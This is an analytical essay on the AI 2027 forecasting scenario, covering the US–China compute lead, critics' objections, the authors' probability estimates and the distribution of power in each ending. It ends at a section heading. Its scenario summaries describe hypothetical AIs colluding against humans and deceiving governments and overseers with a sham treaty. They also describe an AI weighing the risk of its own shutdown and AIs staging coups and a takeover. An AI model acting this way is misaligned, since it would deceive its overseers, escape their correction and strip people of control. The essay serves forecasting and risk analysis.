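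OpenBrain's lead doesn't allow the United States to defeat China, and Agent-5 doesn't try to defeat DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both countries build huge robot industries and armies. In 2029, the AIs propose a sham peace agreement that replaces them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1.

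In the story, the stronger AI, Agent-5, compromises for two reasons. The AIs would rather not fight each other, and Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. In late 2027 humans still control nuclear weapons and could shut Agent-5 down, while a delay of a few years would barely reduce what it hopes to gain in space. An AI with a large lead can therefore prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a risky attempt to take all of it.

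The race ending doesn't make clear how large a share each AI gets, so readers can't tell how much the extra months helped Agent-5 in the bargain. Consensus-1 turns the Earth's surface into Agent-4's idea of a utopia, full of laboratories and datacenters. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says that this world also represents the Chinese AI's goals, but that the authors left out the details "because it didn't seem important".

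### The slowdown ending: the lead disappears and returns

In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who find enough evidence of deception to shut it down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English, so people can see when it is plotting. Safer-1 is also less capable, with a multiplier of 20 against Agent-4's 70.

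In October, OpenBrain builds a worse model than it had in September, while DeepCent keeps making progress. By December 2027, the two companies' AIs are about equally capable. In January 2028, OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, reaches the level Agent-4 had reached in October. The slowdown therefore sets OpenBrain back about three months, roughly the lead it would have had without one. DeepCent's lag at the branch point was almost exactly the time OpenBrain could spend on safety without falling behind.

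In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to protect America's position. The government shuts down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant compute from 20% to 50%. Other American companies have 20%, but it is spread over small sites, needed for critical services or too hard to secure.

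The merger also ends the race between American companies. The other companies' leaders give up their projects in return for a place in OpenBrain's new management, so it no longer matters whether they were three or nine months behind. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute. In earlier years, brilliant researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek did. By December 2027, AIs do all the AI research in both countries, and the side with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

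China sees that it may soon fall too far behind to recover. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government trusts the other and the talks end without an agreement. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't stop to investigate without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that doesn't work.

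The two sides also try to sabotage each other. American cyberattacks and the precautions DeepCent has to take against them slow the company by about 25% in December and 40% by February. OpenBrain slows down too, but by less.

By February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again. Safer-3 gives it a multiplier of 200, while DeepCent-1 gives DeepCent 150. If the multipliers alone determined the companies' speeds, DeepCent would need 1.33 months to match a month of OpenBrain's progress, so its lag would grow by about ten days each month. If the 150 doesn't already include the 40% loss from sabotage, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90, and its lag would grow by about 1.2 months each month.

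Even this may understate the difference, because OpenBrain might be faster without AI too. It has five times the compute, so its human researchers could run many more experiments. AI 2027 doesn't say whether its figures allow for this. But at a multiplier of 200, even a one-month lead equals almost 17 years of ordinary algorithmic work.

OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with Safer-4 in April 2028, when DeepCent is still "hot on their tails". Some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers ask for more time to check that Safer-4 is safe, but the company decides it can't wait. It used up an earlier lead making its AIs safer, and it doesn't feel able to give up the new one.

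Superhuman design work doesn't immediately produce superhuman armies, since both countries still have to convert factories and build robots. In July, before either side has attacked, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. DeepCent-2 admits that it is misaligned and doesn't care about China. The AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, because it and its allies are more powerful, and that DeepCent-2 will get the rest.

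AI 2027 doesn't give the exact split of resources between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, the split comes from something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation. The only figure the story gives for the deal is the extra few percent of the resources that DeepCent-2 will accept in return for letting Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

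As in the race ending, a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces the deal and runs on its own special chips. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither can gain by backing out halfway. Safer-4 reports the real terms to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders that it has negotiated an ordinary peace treaty.

In 2030, the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. The committee that commands OpenBrain's AIs holds the real power. It has 10 to 20 members, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the president. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee keeps that power or returns it to democratic institutions.

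## How AI 2027's authors derived and defended the gap

Many readers of AI 2027 thought it underestimated China. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes the American lead to compute. According to the post, China is 3 to 6 months behind the United States through 2028 in the scenario. The team uses each country's share of the world's AI chips to estimate how much compute its leading project can use, and concludes that America will have a modest lead. The post doesn't explain how the team converted a lead in compute into a lead in months.

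### From countries to projects

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, even if China kept smuggling chips and made more of its own. This was partly because the team guessed that export controls made computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

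On these figures, America has five times as much compute as China. But many companies share each country's chips, and a model's quality depends on how much compute one project can use. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's total and didn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

AI 2027 assumes that China, unlike America, pools its chips. From 2026, China puts 10% of the world's compute, or two-thirds of its own, into a single national project. The leading American company has 15–20% of the world's compute, 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

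The AI Futures Project considers this estimate generous to China because it assumes that America keeps enforcing its export controls badly, that China centralises almost all its compute while America centralises hardly any, and that China nearly finishes doing so by 2027. If any of these assumptions is wrong, America's lead in compute is larger.

The compute figures in AI 2027 come from *Compute Forecast* (2025) by Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors. *Compute Forecast* projects that China will use about 13% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and devote 90% of that to AGI. China's national project would then have about 12% of the world's compute, up from 2% at the end of 2024, although China's total share hardly changes. The leading American company would have 20%, about 1.7 times as much as China's project.

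Later estimates of China's share depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. The *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a later scenario, cites 11.5% from the same data, measured in gigawatts, which gives more weight to inefficient chips. Dean counted the chips that China uses, including half of those owned outside the United States and China, because many of these are in Malaysia and Singapore. If China could use only 5% of the world's compute and pooled two-thirds of it, an American company with 15–20% would have about five times as much as the Chinese project.

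### The missing step from compute to months

A simple way to convert a compute ratio into a lag is to ask how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and its own compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g).

For example, if the leader's compute doubles every year and it has twice as much as the follower, the lag is 12 months.

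Dean expects the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's to grow 3.4-fold, because its share of the total also rises. The company's growth rate is the better one here, since the question is when that company had less compute. The table also includes a ratio of 5, which compares America's total compute stock with China's.

| What grows, and how fast | Lag at a ratio of 1.5 | Lag at a ratio of 2 | Lag at a ratio of 5 |
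|---|---|---|---|
| World compute, 2.25-fold a year | 6.0 months | 10.3 months | 23.8 months |
| Leading company's compute, 3.4-fold a year | 4.0 months | 6.8 months | 15.8 months |
| Leading company's compute and shared algorithms, about 10-fold a year | 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 8.3 months |

At the leading company's growth rate, a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times equals 4 to 7 months of growth, close to the stated 3 to 6 months. Dean expects growth to slow during 2027, and based on the supplement's quarterly figures, the lags would lengthen to about 5 and 8 months by the end of that year.

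The last row allows for better algorithms. RAND, a policy research institute, reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. If both projects use the same algorithms, the follower has today's methods but fewer chips. When the leader had that number of chips, its methods were worse, so it only reached the follower's current level later. This reduces the lag to between two and four months.

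Scott Alexander later equated ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. By that rule of thumb, 1.5 times the compute gives a lead of two to four months, and twice the compute gives four to seven. The range of three to six months is therefore reasonable if the compute shares are right.

Alexander's own estimate of the gap is much longer. He thinks America has ten times as much compute as China, and that China hopes to limit its lag in models to a "manageable" one to two years. He compares whole countries and doesn't assume a Chinese national project. In AI 2027's derivation, pooling accounts for most of the reduction in the lag to a few months. Without it, a fivefold American advantage would equal about 16 months of growth in compute.

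The formula poorly fits the situation when the team was writing. OpenAI had at least five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, which under the formula should have put DeepSeek 16 to 23 months behind, or 8 to 12 months if the two shared algorithms. But Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, describes China as about six months behind America's best internal models until early 2027.

Part of the explanation may be that companies use compute for different things. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about a third of its compute in 2024 to serve customers and only 40% for training. Imitating a model also takes fewer resources than inventing one. If compute ratios overstated China's lag in 2025, they could do so in 2027 as well, and a ratio of 1.5 to 2 might amount to a lead of less than three months.

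### What leaks and theft do to the lead

The AI Futures Project argues that neither country can have a large lead in algorithms, because every company is constantly taking the others' ideas. Researchers can learn a lot about a rival's AI by talking to it or reading published papers, and companies hire each other's top staff and ask them for technical secrets. The team says this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

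This argument was meant to show that Chinese talent wouldn't produce a Chinese lead, but it also implies a limit on any American lead. If good ideas soon reach everyone, America's advantage has to come from compute.

Secrets are also much easier to steal than model weights. Dean estimates that a thief would need only about a kilobyte of text a month to get important insights, compared with two terabytes a month for weights. That is about two billion times less data, though Dean calls it a million times less. About 1,000 people at a leading American company knew enough to give away important secrets at the end of 2024. Dean thinks even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have worked.

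OpenBrain gradually closes this route. Dean guesses that the number of staff with access to its most important secrets rises to 2,000 at the end of 2026, then falls to 200 by August 2027 and 100 by December. The number leaking to China falls from 20 to one and then to none. These guesses start from an assumed spy rate of 0.5%, roughly the rate among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

Stealing the weights gives the thief a finished model, so it can close most of a gap at once. At a workshop on AI security in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. This supports including a theft in the story, but not dating it to early 2027 or including only one. AI 2027's team considered a second theft a toss-up when writing the story. It decided against one partly because OpenBrain could act quickly to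 make another attempt much slower, and partly because China, only two or three months behind by then, had less to gain.

Dean also gives AI research progress multipliers for both projects, which provide another way to check the lag. For each date, the last column of this table shows how much earlier OpenBrain had reached DeepCent's multiplier, assuming that OpenBrain's multiplier grew at a steady percentage rate between the dates Dean lists.

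| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 7 months |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1 month |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.3 months |
| December 2027 (race ending) | 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 months |

The theft cuts the lag by about seven months. The August figure fits the two months in the story, but the December figure is shorter than the three months the race ending gives for November.

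The AI Futures Project describes China's lag in its scenario as 3 to 6 months "through 2028" and adds that China never fully closes the gap. None of the lags in this table is in that range. But in AI 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind when OpenBrain has to choose whether to slow down, and it draws level if OpenBrain slows down.

Faster research also shortens the time lead that extra compute alone provides. Suppose both projects still shared all their algorithms in August 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, and that this made algorithms improve 25 times faster than usual. It would then take only about nine days for better algorithms to improve OpenBrain's AI as much as doubling its compute would. To be two months ahead, OpenBrain must be keeping its newest algorithms from DeepCent. Extra chips help it find them sooner, but it needs good security to turn them into a lead. The AI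 Futures Project doubts, however, that leaks will stop entirely by 2027 or 2028, because strict security slows research and drives researchers away.

Sabotage also helps the leader. About ten people polled at another security workshop typically answered that America could gain an extra month on China within three months if its AI could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's AI. Dean expects OpenBrain to have a 50-fold advantage by December 2027. American attacks slow DeepCent by 10% in August and 40% in December, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by only 3% and 5%.

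### Why 1,000 times the labour gives 25 times the speed

Several critics said the team had ignored Chinese talent. China has about four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replied that America also recruits from the rest of the world, but it was willing to suppose that China had two to four times as much talent. It argued that even that advantage would hardly matter, because a workforce 1,000 times larger, with every worker as good as the best human researcher, would speed up progress only 25-fold.

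Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the figure of 25 as follows:

1. **Make every researcher 30 times faster.** Each then has only a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of thinking. From small surveys, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their usual speed, and that with a thirtieth they would work at 22%. Since 30 × 0.22 is about 7, research becomes 7 times faster.
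2. **Add 30 times as many researchers.** They can design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones sooner, but still have to share the same chips. This multiplies the speed by 3.
3. **Make them all as good as the best.** This multiplies it by 2.5.
4. **Allow for blind spots.** Copies of one AI may all miss the same thing, which roughly halves the total, to about 26.

These numbers rest on little evidence. Only six AI safety researchers answered the question about having a tenth of the compute. Their median answer was 60% of normal speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40% because frontier research needs more compute. The figure for better researchers came from eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A separate survey of five people from frontier companies led to a similar total, 24, after two large adjustments.

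Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried adding up the separate ways such AIs could help, which gave a speedup of 417. They rejected that figure because it felt too high. The estimate of 26 has a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

Even if 25 is right, having two to four times as much talent could still matter. Extra researchers bring diminishing returns, so the first doubling of a workforce helps more than the tenth. If 30 times as many researchers make progress 3 times faster, and each doubling helps by the same percentage, then twice as many make it about 1.25 times faster and four times as many make it about 1.6 times faster. By the same method, 1.5 to 2 times as much compute makes research only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. On the team's own numbers, a two- to fourfold Chinese talent advantage could therefore cancel out America's compute advantage in algorithmic research.

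America could still train larger models. Human talent would also stop mattering once AIs did the research, because the project with more chips could run more AI researchers. The reply to the critics is therefore much stronger for late 2027 than for 2025 or 2026, when people still do most of the research.

The AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that OpenAI considers compute more important. But Dean estimates that only 4% of that compute went into research experiments in 2024.

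Other critics think 25 is too high. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its title from the rule that speeding up one part of a process doesn't help much if the other parts stay slow. If these critics are right, extra researchers are worth even less, which strengthens the argument that compute matters more than talent. Superintelligence would also take longer to arrive, giving China more time to build chips.

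### Whether American companies are really months apart

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals. Max Harms, in his response for MIRI, called it "very wrong" to treat other companies as three or more months behind. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were very close to each other, and that the race between them was a big part of the story. He expected rivals' models to be less than two months behind the best one in January 2027, and he expected no clear leader by August.

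Kokotajlo replied that the team's war games didn't treat the companies as one, and that he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised. He still considered a single leader a reasonable guess. Even if the companies were level in 2025 because OpenAI had faltered, he expected regression to the mean (the tendency of unusual situations to become more normal) to give one of them a lead of a couple of months within a few years. This assumes that a clear leader is normal. If OpenAI's early lead was unusual, regression to the mean would lead to a close race.

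Lifland went further in 2026, when he told AXRP that the team could have predicted a close race if it had foreseen how widely compute would be spread. But Dean had already forecast such a spread in the team's compute supplement. He expected the largest two or three companies each to have 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. His detailed version gives OpenAI 20%, Google's AGI effort 16% and xAI 12%.

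At the growth rates used above, OpenAI's advantage over Google amounts to a lead of about two months, or just over one if they share algorithms. That is less than the 3 to 9 months in the story. The team used similar reasoning about compute to explain the gap with China, but not the gap between American companies.

Harms also argued that followers benefit from a slipstream, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results, and some of them spy. He expected companies to keep releasing their best models to attract staff and investors, which gives rivals something to copy. In 2026, Anthropic said Chinese labs were close behind partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

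AI 2027 argues that a small lead can grow because better AIs speed up their owner's research. In the scenario, OpenBrain also keeps its best models to itself and tells fewer people its secrets. This could happen, but only once AIs contribute a lot to research and companies stop releasing their best models. Until then, the slipstream effect, in which followers benefit from the leader's progress, probably matters more. The team relies on this effect when it argues that neither the US nor China can get far ahead in algorithms.

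Lifland suggests that one company might still come to dominate without a large technical lead. Even if several companies' AIs are about equally good, the government may favour one company. If it uses that company's AIs and does what its chief executive wants, Lifland thinks the company could "probably just crush their competitors". OpenBrain's position in the story might then depend more on politics than on how many months ahead it is.

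### Chinese algorithms, chips and energy

Harms thought China could be level or even ahead by August 2027. He argued that a centralised Chinese effort might find better algorithms and make up for its worse hardware while American companies were still competing with each other.

The AI Futures Project replied that if there was a gap in algorithms, America was probably ahead. DeepSeek's R1 model had seemed to show the opposite because early reports put its training budget at $6 million. A later analysis put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, and DeepSeek had bought many of its chips just before export controls began. Comparisons with American models released around the same time suggested that those models performed better for their price.

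China could also make its own chips. Huawei already designs some that are almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it gets the silicon wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips. SMIC, China's main alternative, produces fewer working chips from each wafer, and they perform worse. To catch up fully, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. The AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

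This reply depends on TSMC continuing production in Taiwan. One commenter was surprised that the team hadn't considered a Chinese invasion in 2025 or 2026, after which "all bets would be off". The post doesn't estimate the lead if TSMC stops production.

The team agrees that China has a big advantage in energy, but a country only needs enough power for the chips it has. Dean expects AI to use about 50 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2027, or roughly 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. A power shortage would matter more if the race continued into the 2030s.

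### If AGI comes later

The AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s. If export controls stayed as weak as they were when it wrote the post, it expected America's lead over China to be slight in 2027 and close to zero by 2030. If the controls were strictly enforced, it expected a strong lead in 2027 that would last until 2035 or beyond.

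In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than AI 2027's model had. On that forecast, the decisive period would begin when the team expected the American lead to have almost disappeared, unless controls became stricter. Moving AI 2027's scenario to 2031 would therefore mean changing the size of the lead as well as the year.

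This is why the team, which would prefer an international agreement to a race, tells anyone who wants to win that enforcing chip controls should be the government's highest priority. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had recommended spending an extra $57 million on enforcement. The AI Futures Project rounded this up to a few hundred million dollars and still thought it would be enough to decide the race.

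Alexander's later figures suggest that America's lead could depend heavily on these controls. In Astral Codex Ten, he cites an estimate that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If America allowed sales of its advanced chips to China, it would add only about twice as much. If the countries' total compute eventually reached the same ratios, his rule of thumb would put America 18 to 36 months ahead without smuggling, 12 to 24 months ahead with smuggling, and 4 to 7 months ahead with chip sales.

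## The odds AI 2027's authors give to its endings

The AI 2027 team thinks the race ending is more likely than the slowdown ending but gives no percentage for either. Since publication, team members have given odds on narrower questions, such as how hard AI will be to align or whether an AI that takes over will kill everyone. Readers can easily mistake these figures for the odds of an ending.

### Why the race ending is the main forecast

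A few weeks after the scenario came out in April 2025, the team answered readers' questions on Astral Codex Ten. One reader suspected the team of flattering politicians, because in the slowdown ending the vice president wins the 2028 election after the administration handles AI well. Kokotajlo replied that the race ending was the team's "best estimate of the truth, full stop." The slowdown ending was its best guess given that the story had to start from the same branch point and end reasonably well.

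The second constraint makes success much harder. By the branch point in October 2027, OpenBrain's AI is already misaligned and the race is nearly over. Kokotajlo thinks a good outcome would be much easier to reach if people took precautions earlier, or if AI took until 2030 to automate coding. The slowdown ending is therefore the team's guess at how humans might rescue a bad situation, not at the most likely way for humans to stay in control overall.

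The team added the slowdown ending partly to see what success would take. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the team also tried to write a slowdown that would work even if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but that every version needed geopolitics they found unrealistic. When the host, Daniel Filan, described the race ending as more likely, Lifland didn't dispute it. He added that the authors had different probabilities for how well things would go, but he didn't give any figures.

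"Likelier" is compatible with a wide range of odds. Someone could call the race ending likelier after giving it 80% and the slowdown ending 10%, or after giving them 30% and 20%.

### The percentages they have given

The figures below come from the 2025 session and Lifland's 2026 interview.

| Who | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Alignment is no harder than in the slowdown ending | 40% |
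| A respondent in the session, 2025 | Everyone dies, if AI takes over | About 50% |
| Lifland, 2026 | Everyone dies, if misaligned AI is in control | Below 50% |
| Lifland, recalling the team's view | AI ends up with the particular goals it has in the story | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| A respondent in the session, 2025 | The world turns out well, but only after intense conflict | 5–10% |
| A respondent in the session, 2025 | Life in 2035 looks more or less normal because AGI was harder to build than expected | About 35% |
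| Kokotajlo, according to Lifland, 2026 | AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | 20% |

Kokotajlo's 40% comes closest to the odds of the slowdown ending, but it is an estimate of how difficult alignment is. He thought there was a 40% chance that alignment is easy enough for a team of more than 100 alignment experts to have better than even odds of success in about three months. He imagined the team having nearly all the compute of the major American AI companies, trustworthy AIs to write its code, and smarter AIs, already caught lying, to study.

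This sets limits on the team's overall chance of success. If alignment is that easy, its chance is between 50% and 100%. If alignment is harder, its chance is between zero and 50%. The overall chance is therefore

- at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and
- at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

The slowdown ending also needs someone to catch the AI, a committee that votes for caution, and a government that pools the companies' chips. If there were a 30% chance of all this happening, humans would have a 6% to 21% chance of solving alignment in this way. Kokotajlo didn't give the 30%, so we can't infer from his 40% how likely he thinks the ending is.

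Lifland's 10–20% is narrower still, because it covers only the kind of goals the AI develops in the story. That AI comes to value broadly useful things, such as knowledge, resources and influence, for their own sake. An AI with other unintended goals could also take over, so the chance of a takeover could be much higher than 20%.

A takeover might not kill everyone, either. The respondent who put the odds of extinction at "like 50/50" reasoned that an AI could build robots that were more useful to it than people, and that humans have driven many animals extinct for similar reasons. But an AI might spare people because it cares about them a little, or as part of an acausal trade, a bargain with distant civilisations that it never contacts, in which each side works out what the other would want. Lifland told AXRP that many of the authors were close to 50% on extinction when they wrote the story.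 He was below 50% because he thought keeping people alive would require so little of the AI.

A "chance of catastrophe" could therefore refer to a takeover or to extinction, which is less likely. A commenter in the session said that people like Alexander and Kokotajlo have a "p(doom)", or probability of disaster, of 20–70%, but this is second-hand, and the commenter also didn't specify the disaster. Alexander's two essays introducing the scenario give no odds for its endings.

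Some of the figures are for futures outside both endings. A 35% chance that life looks roughly normal in 2035 because AGI proved harder to build leaves at most 65% for both kinds of ending combined. The 5–10% is for a good world that comes only after something like a world war or an AI-released bioweapon, neither of which happens in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so he can't have thought either ending was likely to happen on the story's schedule.

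Kokotajlo said that the team had run about 40 wargames and that a world war broke out in roughly 15% of them, though he hadn't compiled exact statistics. Even if the players behaved exactly as real leaders would, six wars in 40 games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%. One reader asked whether the team had tested the wargames by playing out the years before the Second World War. Kokotajlo considered a world war very plausible, but thought a deal, a coup or a revolution was more likely.

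The team's odds for alignment rest on much less analysis than its forecasts of compute. Lifland says the AI in the story is misaligned mainly because most of the team already expected that when they started. He says he is "generally confused" about the chance that alignment goes well. He has tried a very simple model in which the chance depends on how much compute a company spends on alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. But he thinks such a model won't be very useful until someone can predict which goals a given training process will produce.

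### Who rules in each ending

Neither ending leaves power widely spread.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who dominates | Misaligned American and Chinese AIs, through a joint successor | A small American committee, through an AI that obeys it |
| Who else has a share | Nobody | The misaligned Chinese AI, which gets a minority of the resources in space |
| What happens to everyone else | They die in 2030 | They become rich and can vote, but don't control the AI |

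In the race ending, a deal between AIs produces the dominant actor. Lifland notes that the joint successor, Consensus-1, is technically one AI but may act much like two cooperating AIs. Either way, humans can't resist it. One respondent in the Astral Codex Ten session expected a single superintelligence in this position to stay in charge forever, since it would control all the compute and only aliens could compete with it.

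The AI Futures Project's summary labels the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover". The committee has the final say over the AI's instructions, and its joint orders override any single member's. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest. Some members fantasise about taking over the world but worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

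Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if AI is aligned, power will by default go to "a double-digit number of tech oligarchs and US executive branch members". He thinks this group would be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial", but that its rule could still fairly be called "technofeudalism". The term compares the people who control the technology to feudal lords on whom everyone else depends. Alexander doesn't say how likely this outcome is.

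*My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests one way the public might prevent technofeudalism. If ordinary people had AIs that could forecast better than any human, those AIs might all warn of it and agree on the best way to stop it. People could then do better than "the usual scattered ineffectual protests". But if AI also becomes extremely persuasive, whoever controls it will have unprecedented political power.

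The committee controls the AIs but mostly leaves elections alone, and the AI Futures Project doesn't expect this arrangement to last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand that it hand that power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to give way or use its AIs to end democracy.

The first outcome could begin with a split in the committee, where a member who wanted to share power told Congress or the press about a plot by the others. As long as the committee was divided, the AIs wouldn't all serve one side, so Congress would have real influence. Control might pass to Congress and later to the public.

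Other members might prefer to keep their power, especially if they feared that a more open government would investigate how they got it. A superintelligent adviser could offer them a plan with little risk and no violence. AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible and says a human power grab is "far from inevitable", but it gives no odds for any of these. It says the members would probably know by 2030 who had won, even if the public didn't.

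The slowdown ending isn't clearly a happy one. One respondent in the session considered it quite compatible with a mediocre future, because so few people would hold immense power and they probably wouldn't be very wise. Another warned that European countries would become American vassal states within a few years even if things went really well, and thought death was more likely. Filan suggested that the slowdown ending was at least better than everyone dying, and Lifland said it probably was.

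In a small but noticeable share of the wargames, other countries banded together and got the United States to develop AI jointly with them, an outcome that appears in neither of AI 2027's endings.

### Why a chance of catastrophe isn't a chance of dominance

Catastrophe and dominance can each happen without the other. A nuclear war could kill billions and leave nobody in charge, and several misaligned AIs could take power from humans without any one of them able to overrule the rest. In the slowdown ending, a small group dominates while most people prosper.

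The law of total probability shows how to work out the chance of either. Divide the future into branches that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. For each branch, multiply its probability by the chance of the event if that branch happens, then add the results:

P(E) = P(B₁) × P(E | B₁) + P(B₂) × P(E | B₂) + … + P(Bₙ) × P(E | Bₙ)

E is the event, the Bs are the branches, and P(E | B₁) means the probability of E if the first branch happens.

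The figures in this example are illustrative and aren't anyone's forecast. "Catastrophe" means that AIs permanently take control from humans or AI causes the death of most people.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of catastrophe in it | Chance of dominance in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superhuman AI in the period | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| The leading project races on | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| The leading project slows down late | 20% | 30% | 75% |
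| Countries reach an early agreement | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The two totals are

- catastrophe: 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 40%
- dominance: 0 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%

If leaders become more cautious and 10 percentage points move from racing on to slowing down late, the chance of catastrophe falls to 35%. The chance of dominance stays at 46%, because one actor is equally likely to dominate in both branches. That fits AI 2027, where the committee's vote determines whether AIs or a few people rule but doesn't spread power more widely. In this example, reducing the chance of dominance requires an early agreement or no superhuman AI.

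The totals also don't show how likely the two events are to happen together. With these figures, the chance of both could be anywhere from 23% to 37%, so the chance of dominance without catastrophe could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. A forecaster who gives only a 40% chance of catastrophe tells us very little about the chance that one actor ends up in charge.

### Does the slowdown ending need too much luck?

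Pessimistic critics don't take the slowdown ending seriously as a forecast because so much has to go right:

- **OpenBrain catches its AI.** The AI Futures Project thinks it "very plausible" that such scheming would go unnoticed.
- **The committee chooses caution.** It votes 6–4, so two members could have reversed the decision.
- **Rival companies cooperate.** They accept token payments for their compute instead of suing or demanding enormous sums.
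- **A few months are enough to solve alignment.** The new researchers find a training method that works before China pulls far ahead.
- **The safety tests are right.** AIs wrote most of the tests for the superintelligent Safer-4, and the human researchers can't keep up with its work.
- **Nobody ruins it afterwards.** China doesn't attack, and no member of the committee seizes power during the 2028 election.

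The race ending depends less on such details, because the AI would take over whether OpenBrain missed the warning signs, ignored them or tried a fix that failed.

The race ending does, however, require the misaligned Agent-4 to give its successor the goals it wants on the first attempt, although its own makers failed to align it. On AXRP, Filan asked Lifland why this should be easier for an AI than for people. Lifland agreed that if alignment is hard for people, it is probably harder for AIs too. But he guessed that Agent-4 could put at least 1,000 times as much effort into the problem, adjusted for quality, and thought it might be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has. Even if Agent-4 failed, its successor could have goals that no human intended, and humans could still lose control.

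The AI Futures Project accepts much of the criticism. It says the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and shows how humanity might muddle through with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles. The project doesn't recommend the ending as a plan, but it argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and others seem to be aiming for something similar, and it challenges them to write out their own path in detail. Most of the staff it spoke to at the leading AI companies didn't expect to need a slowdown.

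Kokotajlo disagrees with the most pessimistic critics about how much luck success would take. The reader who asked him about alignment on Astral Codex Ten had started out 95–97% sure that aligning a neural network smarter than its makers is impossible, because no general method can predict what every program will do and neural networks are no easier to predict than ordinary programs. That argument doesn't show that alignment is impossible, because a company has to understand only the system it builds and can choose a design that is easier to check. OpenBrain does this in the slowdown ending by going back to an AI that reasons in English.

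If Kokotajlo's 40% is right, the slowdown ending's technical success wouldn't take a miracle, but it is still a poor bet, because the chance of failure could be as high as 80% even with all those experts and chips. One respondent in the session would nevertheless advise the United States to pause on its own in AI 2027's situation and use every available incentive and threat to make China stop too. Lifland told AXRP that humanity "barely got by" in the slowdown ending, and that the team's next scenario would show what a very high chance of success would require.

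## Two follow-up scenarios: a one-month race and a takeover by a chief executive

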